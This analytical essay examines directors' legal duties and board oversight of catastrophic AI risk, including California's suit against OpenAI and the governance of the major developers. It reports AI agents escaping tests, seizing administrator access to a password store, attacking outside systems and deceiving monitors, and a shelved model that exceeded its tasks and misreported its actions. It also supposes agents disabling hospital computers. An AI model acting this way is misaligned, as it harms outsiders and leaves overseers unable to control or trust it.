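The state's own suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, has a better chance. Bonta doesn't have to show that the state lost anything, and he can ask for financial penalties. His office had also been investigating since August, according to its press release *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI answered the subpoena mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted documents, according to the complaint. But it told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). In one case the state describes, agents got administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords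 and keys.

The first of Bonta's two claims is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the safety or comfort of the whole community. States have had mixed results using this old doctrine against modern products. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint in homes, but in 2021 a California judge rejected a similar claim against opioid makers. California would have to persuade a judge that tests on a company's own servers endanger the public. The break-ins help its case because they show that the danger spread beyond those servers.

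Bonta also claims that OpenAI misled people about its safety. In the complaint, he contrasts its promises with models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This claim is probably easier to win, because the judge would only need to decide whether OpenAI's statements matched the facts, not how safe an AI test has to be. In the SEC's case against SolarWinds, too, the claim that survived longest concerned a statement on the company's website.

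California wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the conduct and pay $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. But a judge might count misleading statements instead, and the total could then be much larger because OpenAI has many users. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after the trial judge had counted each piece of its misleading marketing for pelvic mesh implants as a separate violation.

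OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to reports it had published and safeguards it had added. The complaint about being singled out is reasonable, but it is a weak legal defense because a company can't usually excuse a nuisance or a false statement by showing that its competitors do the same.

Bonta also accused OpenAI of having "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Delaware judges use "red flags" for warnings that directors ignore, but Bonta did not sue any directors. Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman, its chief executive and a director, in June over the safety of ChatGPT. The plaintiff in a product-liability case, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), also sued both.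 Neither suit names the other directors, whose job is to oversee Altman.

### What investors have sued over

Shareholders have sued a board over AI, but not over catastrophic risk. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports on a derivative suit in California federal court against the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The shareholders accuse the directors of ignoring warnings that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. They say this led to a costly "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric data.

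It makes sense that shareholders started with ordinary risks. Statutes cover copyright and biometric privacy, so the shareholders can point to laws they say Alphabet broke. Each earlier lawsuit against the company can count as a warning to the board, and settlements put a dollar amount on the harm. There is usually no statute covering a near miss in a safety test, and no dollar amount attached to it.

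Investors have also brought securities suits against companies for allegedly exaggerating what their AI could do, a practice often called AI washing. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks securities suits, counted 15 AI-related class actions in 2024, up from seven the year before. In June 2025, Apple shareholders sued the company, alleging that it had overstated how soon its Siri assistant would get advanced AI features.

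Investors could bring the same kind of suit if a listed developer exaggerated its safety. If Anthropic said that its test agents couldn't reach the internet, and its shares fell when the agents attacked a hospital, investors would have a plausible case. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) cites a favorite line of the financial columnist Matt Levine, "everything is securities fraud", by which he means that almost any corporate disaster can lead to a claim that investors weren't warned. But Anthropic has warned its investors at great length, and a developer that describes a danger honestly can win a securities suit even if what it did was very dangerous.

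### A test case for the oversight duty

Suppose a Delaware company trains frontier models and has a board committee for safety. In the spring its agents twice escape from tests and break into other companies' systems, and worried employees write to their managers. In August the agents disable computers at hospitals in three states, and 60 patients die. The company pays $4 billion to victims and customers. Its shareholders then bring a derivative suit to recover the money from the directors.

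They would sue under *Caremark*, and the result would depend mostly on what the directors had known.

| What the directors knew | Most similar case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because managers never passed on the warnings | SolarWinds | Dismissed, unless the committee existed only on paper |
| They heard the warnings and approved a fix that came too late | Marriott | Dismissed |
| They heard that agents were hacking outsiders and that staff were ignoring the company's published safety framework, and kept the tests going to meet a launch date | Clovis | Goes ahead |

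Clovis Oncology was a small drug company whose future depended on one cancer drug. Its shareholders sued, alleging that managers were overstating the drug's results by breaking the rules of its clinical trial, and that the directors saw reports showing this but did nothing. In 2019 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the suit proceed. The court said a board must oversee a company more rigorously when regulations govern its "mission critical" operations. An AI developer that knowingly misreported its safety tests would be in a very similar position.

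#### When the company's own system does the harm

Marriott was the victim of a crime, and the SolarWinds judge doubted that a crime by outsiders was connected closely enough to anything the board did. Neither point would help these directors, because their own company built and ran the agents that attacked the hospitals.

That doesn't automatically mean the company broke the law. California's computer crime law requires knowledge, and the federal hacking law generally requires intent. The warnings from the spring would help to show that the company knew what its agents were likely to do and, if they reached the board, that the directors knew too.

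A director who has heard about two break-ins can't plausibly be surprised by a third. But even a slow or inadequate plan counts as an effort, and under Delaware law that is normally enough to avoid a finding of bad faith. The difference from the cyber cases therefore makes it easier for shareholders to show that the directors had a duty, but hardly any easier to show that they acted in bad faith.

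#### When a safety law applies

No law specified how Marriott or SolarWinds had to protect its systems, but SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If directors know the company is ignoring its framework, they know it is breaking the law. In a 2011 case about a coal company where an explosion had killed 29 miners, a Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Directors can't defend deliberate lawbreaking as a business decision, even if they expect it to be profitable.

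SB 53 also makes it harder for directors to know nothing, since they must receive employees' confidential reports about catastrophic risks at least once a quarter. In the example, such a report would move the directors out of the table's first row.

The weakness is that the developer writes the framework. Directors have a clear rule to enforce if the framework commits the company to stop testing whenever an agent reaches the internet, but almost none if it only requires "appropriate measures". A cautious lawyer may well recommend the vaguer wording, which would lower the directors' risk of being sued but give the public less protection from the models.

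#### Without a safety law

*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, an essay from Harvard's ethics center, argues that directors might be liable even if no statute applied. It suggests that AI could be the extreme case the SolarWinds judge left open, because the harm might be so large. It also mentions non-binding industry rules, which could show that a board knew it should act.

That is possible, but the judge was speculating about a case that wasn't before him, and no Delaware court has yet held directors liable on this basis. Akin Gump, a law firm that advises boards, points out that AI oversight also lacks the clear minimum requirements that apply to audit committees, and concludes that directors can't be wholly confident they have done enough. Directors probably have less to fear than that implies, because the lack of a minimum also makes it hard for shareholders to prove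 that a board knowingly did too little.

Directors of companies that deploy AI face even less legal risk. Shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith. The Harvard essay suggests that routine use of AI could support a claim if the harm was foreseeable, but foreseeable harm is evidence of carelessness, not bad faith. An AI purchasing agent is also rarely as central to a retailer's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. Directors would be at more risk if their bank or hospital let an AI agent break a specific regulation after the board had heard about the problem.

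### Who could bring the suit?

Proving bad faith is the largest obstacle, and a board can make it harder to prove by setting up a committee to oversee the risk. Even if OpenAI's briefings to its Safety and Security Committee turned out to be superficial, shareholders would struggle to argue that no reporting system existed.

They would also need to own shares, and to have owned them when the events happened. Under Delaware law, someone who bought Anthropic's stock when it went public in November can't bring a derivative suit over a decision the board made in July. OpenAI is still private, and its shares belong mainly to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, other large investors and employees. Most of them hope for a successful public offering, which a lawsuit accusing the board of bad faith could spoil. The foundation could sue, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

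Derivative suits may also be difficult to bring at SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies block such suits by shareholders who own less than 3 percent of the stock, and very few investors own that much of a company as large as SpaceX.

#### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Shareholders suing a board today would have far fewer company records than Boeing's shareholders had. Delaware's March 2025 amendments leave them mainly with formal documents, such as charters, board and committee minutes, materials given to the board, and annual financial statements. Shareholders must also describe their purpose in more detail and ask only for records that relate to it. To get anything else, they have to show a compelling need and present clear and convincing evidence that the document is essential to their purpose.

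The change protects managers more than directors. Shareholders can still get a slide that warned the board about escaped agents, and minutes showing that nobody discussed it. They lose access to an engineer's email that a manager decided not to forward, which they might need to sue the manager or to show that managers withheld information from the board's committee. If the company kept no minutes, a judge can order it to hand over the closest equivalent, so a board can't avoid scrutiny entirely by putting little in writing.

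Shareholders of AI companies have some other sources of information. OpenAI and METR have published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack, and California's suit could reveal more if the state is allowed to demand internal documents. The state's case might help a future suit against directors more than any request for documents by shareholders.

### Does public benefit status help?

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. This gives the directors useful protection if they want to be careful. Suppose a board delays a model for six months and gives up $5 billion. Shareholders of an ordinary company could complain that the board had sacrificed their money, though they would probably lose a suit because judges rarely second-guess such decisions. Directors of a public benefit corporation can reply that protecting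 the public is part of their job.

Public benefit corporation status does much less to punish a reckless board. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company have no duty to the people it affects, so the families of the hospital patients couldn't sue under these rules. Only shareholders can, and they must own at least 2 percent of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million of it if that is less. Two percent of Anthropic would be $30 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation, but since the company listed, $2 million of stock has been enough, which is about 24,100 shares at the offer price.

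Even a shareholder who qualifies to sue would have trouble winning. The directors meet their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that some sensible person might approve. They could argue that releasing a risky model also served the public, for example by speeding up medical research. And unless the company's charter says otherwise, balancing profit and the public interest badly isn't in itself bad faith, so a charter can protect directors from paying damages for it.

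### When nobody is left to sue

In the example, shareholders could sue for the company's own loss of $4 billion, but not for the value of the 60 lives. If a disaster were much larger than the company, the suit would recover an even smaller share of the harm, and the company would already be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages it owed.

The worst disasters would leave no one alive to bring a lawsuit, or no working court to hear it. Suppose a board has $100 million to spend on safety, and can reduce either the chance of an accident that kills 100 people or the chance of one that kills everyone. If it cared only about lawsuits, it would spend all the money on preventing the smaller accident, because no one could sue after the larger one.

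Directors have other concerns, and they would die in the larger disaster too. But a director who accepts a small chance of that disaster in return for a large profit also accepts it for several billion people who share none of the profit. Ordinary liability is supposed to correct this by making a company pay for the harm it does to others, but it can't do so here.

Lawsuits are also slow. Boeing's directors settled three years after the first 737 MAX crash. Some executives at the leading AI developers say that AI will transform the world within three years. If they believe this, they have little reason to worry about a settlement in 2030.

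### What an injunction could do

An injunction is the only remedy in these suits that could directly prevent a catastrophe, because a court can grant it before the harm occurs. The plaintiffs, including Florida, which asked for one in September, want very different injunctions.

| Suit | Order sought | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LASST | OpenAI must not knowingly access computers without authorization, directly or through agents | Staff may not know what the agents are doing |
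| California | OpenAI must change its business practices | Someone has to define and check safe testing |
| Florida | OpenAI must not develop new models without independent oversight | Someone has to choose the overseers |
| Public Citizen and others | Five developers must stop developing new models | A judge may leave this to legislators |

The order LASST seeks is the least demanding and might also be the least effective. It mostly repeats existing law, and the word "knowingly" would let OpenAI argue after the next attack, as it can about the last one, that it did not act knowingly. An order to keep test agents off the internet and have people monitor them would be far more useful. California is better placed to get such an order, partly because the state's courts generally presume that an injunction serves the public when a statute provides for one and the government is likely to win.

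Even a request that a court has not yet ruled on can have some effect. According to Reuters, as cited by Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI had many other reasons to pause, so the timing is weak evidence that the lawsuit caused the pause.

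An order against one developer also leaves its rivals free to carry on, so OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is stronger as an objection to such an order than as a legal defense. Developers can't easily solve this by agreeing to slow down together. A separate lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A court order that covered all the leading developers would avoid both problems, but only Public Citizen and its partners have asked for one, and their request is the least likely to succeed.

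A suit against a company can still reach its directors. If California got OpenAI's board to certify every year that the company was following a court order, much as the Federal Trade Commission did with Equifax's board, the directors would have a specific legal duty concerning misalignment. A director who signed the certificate knowing the company was breaking the order would be much easier to accuse of bad faith than any director in the cyber cases.

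## What do boards now do about AI risk, and can they act on it?

So far, insurers and shareholder lawsuits have given directors little reason to ask about misaligned AI. Boards have put AI on their agendas anyway, but mostly because of other risks.

### Companies that use AI

EY tracks board oversight of AI with the same kind of counts that show how cyber risk reached board committees. In 2025, 40 percent of the 80 Fortune 100 companies in its sample said a board committee was responsible for AI, up from 11 percent a year earlier. And 48 percent listed AI among the risks their boards oversee, up from 16 percent.

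In 2018, five years after the Target breach, the share of companies with a committee responsible for cybersecurity was 72 percent. For AI, the share reached 40 percent less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, without a shock like the Target breach. Companies could probably move this quickly because most large ones already had a committee that heard about cyber risk, and adding AI to its charter takes much less work than starting from nothing.

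Many boards discuss AI without formally assigning it to a committee. In a 2025 survey by NACD, the directors' association, 62 percent of directors said their full boards set aside time for AI, but only 27 percent said their boards had written it into a committee's charter. In a Deloitte survey of about 700 directors and executives around the world, published the same year, 31 percent said AI wasn't on their board's agenda, and 66 percent said their board had little or no knowledge or experience of it.

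None of these surveys shows whether directors discuss misaligned agents. The legal advice directors get is mostly about ordinary risks. *Board Oversight of AI* (Giunta and Suvanto, 2024) gives three main examples: a New York City chatbot that told businesses they could fire workers for complaining about sexual harassment, a health-care algorithm that was less likely to pick out Black patients for extra care, and a property website that lost over $300 million on homes its algorithm had priced badly. The paper also advises boards to make sure they hear promptly about serious AI incidents, which would include an agent that went out of control.

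*AI in the Boardroom*, by Bafus, Bell and Grasso, compares directors' duties on AI to those on cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a good model for setting up regular reports, but its reports are largely about keeping intruders out, and a company's own AI agent already has access to its systems.

A bank's directors can't retrain a model that the bank rents from a developer, but they can limit the damage it could do. For example, they could require a person to approve any payment above $10,000 by an AI agent, and ask for a quarterly count of the times agents tried to exceed their permissions. Neither step requires much technical knowledge.

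### Proxy advisers and shareholder votes

The proxy adviser ISS frightened directors in 2014 by urging shareholders to vote out most of Target's board. Its rival Glass Lewis has had a policy on AI since 2025, but it generally won't oppose directors under that policy unless poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders. ISS had no separate rule for AI in its 2025 guidelines, though it can oppose directors for any serious failure to oversee risk. Directors are therefore unlikely to lose many votes over a near miss that doesn't harm shareholders.

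Proxy advisers may also be losing influence. Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing its standard recommendations in 2027, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to examine the industry.

Shareholders have also voted on AI. In 2024, proposals for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines won about 43 percent of the vote at Netflix and 37 percent at Apple. At Amazon, a proposal for a new board committee on AI got only about 10 percent. None passed. Their supporters were mostly worried about jobs, copyright and human rights.

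At Alphabet and Meta, proposals about AI and misinformation got less than 20 percent that year, but founders' votes make those totals understate support among other shareholders. If a founder with 60 percent of the votes opposes a proposal and it gets 17 percent, that support came from the remaining 40 percent, so about 43 percent of the other shareholders' votes were in favor.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's directors have the clearest formal power to stop a model's release. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the company but can appoint and remove all its directors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI agreed to this in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and in return the state did not object to the company's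 restructuring.

The memorandum also goes further than the usual rules for public benefit corporations, which let directors weigh the public's interests against profit. On safety and security, OpenAI's board may not consider shareholders' financial interests, only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The attorney general can go to court to enforce the agreement.

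Managers normally make the decision, though. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is safe enough to release, a group of staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides. The committee has to intervene if it disagrees.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

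The committee also depends on managers for information. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the board's regular materials, plus anything else it gets about safety. But if managers don't tell the board that agents have escaped from a test, he won't find out this way. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the escapes that came before the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has any staff of its own.

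Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are supposed to supervise themselves. Delaware's attorney general gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have at least two directors who aren't on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter was the only one until September, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who is a nonvoting observer on the company's board. California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, so it's less clear that he meets its version of the requirement.

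### Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. One of those four choices needs additional approval. Shareholders elect the other three directors, but a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote.

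Public shareholders therefore couldn't repeat the campaign against Target's board. Even if they all voted against a director, the founders could outvote them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses only after the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days.

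The trust chooses its own members. Anthropic says the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in June. The other trustees run a global health organization, run a national security think tank, or teach physics at Harvard. One of the five seats was empty in October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. He also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

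Anthropic's trust can elect directors, but that is a slow way to stop a model's release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and one other executive made the decision and shared it with the board and the trust. If the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, they would have to persuade their chosen directors to overrule him, or replace them with directors who would.

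Even the trust's majority on the board has depended on the trust filling its seats. On October 7, one of those seats had been vacant since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter in force before the share sale let the chief executive break ties. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

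Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic must tell the trust before it takes certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, loops reports.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The other leading American developers have no foundation or trust above the board. Google's AI laboratory belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes. Alphabet's directors also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and YouTube, so they have to divide their time between catastrophic risk and these other businesses.

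Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and holds about 60 percent of its votes. Elon Musk runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes. The directors of either company could vote to stop a release, but Zuckerberg or Musk could then replace them.

| Developer | Who can stop a release | Who controls the election of directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, or the Foundation's safety committee | The Foundation |
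| Anthropic | Amodei, unless the board overrules him | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) |
| Google | Managers, unless Alphabet's board overrules them | Page and Brin |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, unless the board overrules him | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | Musk, unless the board overrules him | Musk |

Outsiders can't easily tell what directors at Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX hear about catastrophic risk. Under California's SB 53, directors at all five companies should at least hear employees' confidential safety concerns every quarter.

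### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized task and one of reporting what it had done.

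These are misalignment problems, and they resemble what OpenAI's agents had done in July. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its unauthorized attacks in the UK institute's simulations. By late September, at least, there was a limit to the misbehavior OpenAI would accept in a product.

It is less clear who made the decision. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traces it to concerns voiced by the company's researchers, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes it as OpenAI's own choice. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman would normally make that choice. The safety committee may have played no part, or may have asked questions that made a release harder to defend, as Kolter says it has done before. Managers may also have expected the committee to object, in which case its power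 influenced the decision without being used.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A model that worked perfectly for customers but could also help someone make a pathogen would be a harder test of the company's safety rules, because withholding it would mean giving up a product people wanted to buy.

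### Are boards the wrong target?

A skeptic could argue that what directors know about catastrophic risk hardly matters. Founders can outvote or replace directors at several of these companies, a developer that slows down may lose to its rivals, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in the company.

The argument about founders is right about Meta and SpaceX, where the chief executive controls the votes and can get his way. But a board can also lose to a chief executive who doesn't control the votes, as OpenAI's did. In November 2023, its directors fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had fired him left. An independent review found that they had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about AI safety. But a board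 that did act on safety would still need those employees to keep working and those investors to keep funding the company.

Founder control can also help safety, because a founder who wants to delay a model doesn't have to fear that shareholders will vote him out. But the company's caution then depends on the beliefs of one person or a small group, which is bad if they are wrong.

Regulators can also restrict a founder. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission made Facebook (now Meta) create an independent privacy committee on its board, whose members could be removed only by a supermajority of directors. Privacy is an ordinary risk, but a regulator or court could demand a similar committee for catastrophic risk if a developer had broken the law.

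Competition is a more serious obstacle. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow frontier model development on its own, because the whole industry would have to slow down together. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, also fall due in the year after September 30, 2026. If the board delayed a model, the company would still have to pay them, with less revenue coming in.

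But many precautions delay work by days rather than months. In July OpenAI restarted its hacking tests within days of finding that agents had taken over an internal system. If the board had required a director's approval to restart a test after an escape, someone outside the team would have had to ask what the agents had been doing. Waiting another week for an answer would hardly have made OpenAI fall behind its competitors.

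The hardest part of the objection to answer is that the harm would fall on outsiders. Better reports to the board don't change whose interests directors must serve. OpenAI's directors must put its mission before profit when they make safety decisions, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions it thinks that rule covers. Directors at the other developers can consider the public but must also consider shareholders' financial interests.

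Directors nevertheless control some things that affect outsiders, including the rules for releasing a model. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's and Europe's laws. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The older policy commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of certain dangerous abilities, and it applies to models used inside the company. The newer one omits that commitment and mostly concerns models that OpenAI releases. But the newer policy is the one that OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for not following. Directors who wanted the stronger promises to bind managers could insist on moving them into the newer policy, but this would also make it easier for shareholders to sue the board if the company broke them.

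Boards also set executives' pay. Kamiya and colleagues found that after cyberattacks, boards tended to cut the chief executive's bonus as a share of total pay. An AI developer's board could hold back part of every executive's bonus until outside investigators had finished examining a serious incident. This would matter little to someone like Zuckerberg or Musk, who already owns a fortune in shares, but it might matter to the managers who decide whether to stop a test.

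Finally, boards can decide who reports to them. A developer's board could give its head of safety the same direct access that many security chiefs now have, with some meetings held without the chief executive. OpenAI's previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain. He may have left for reasons unrelated to safety, but a board should ask him why in private.
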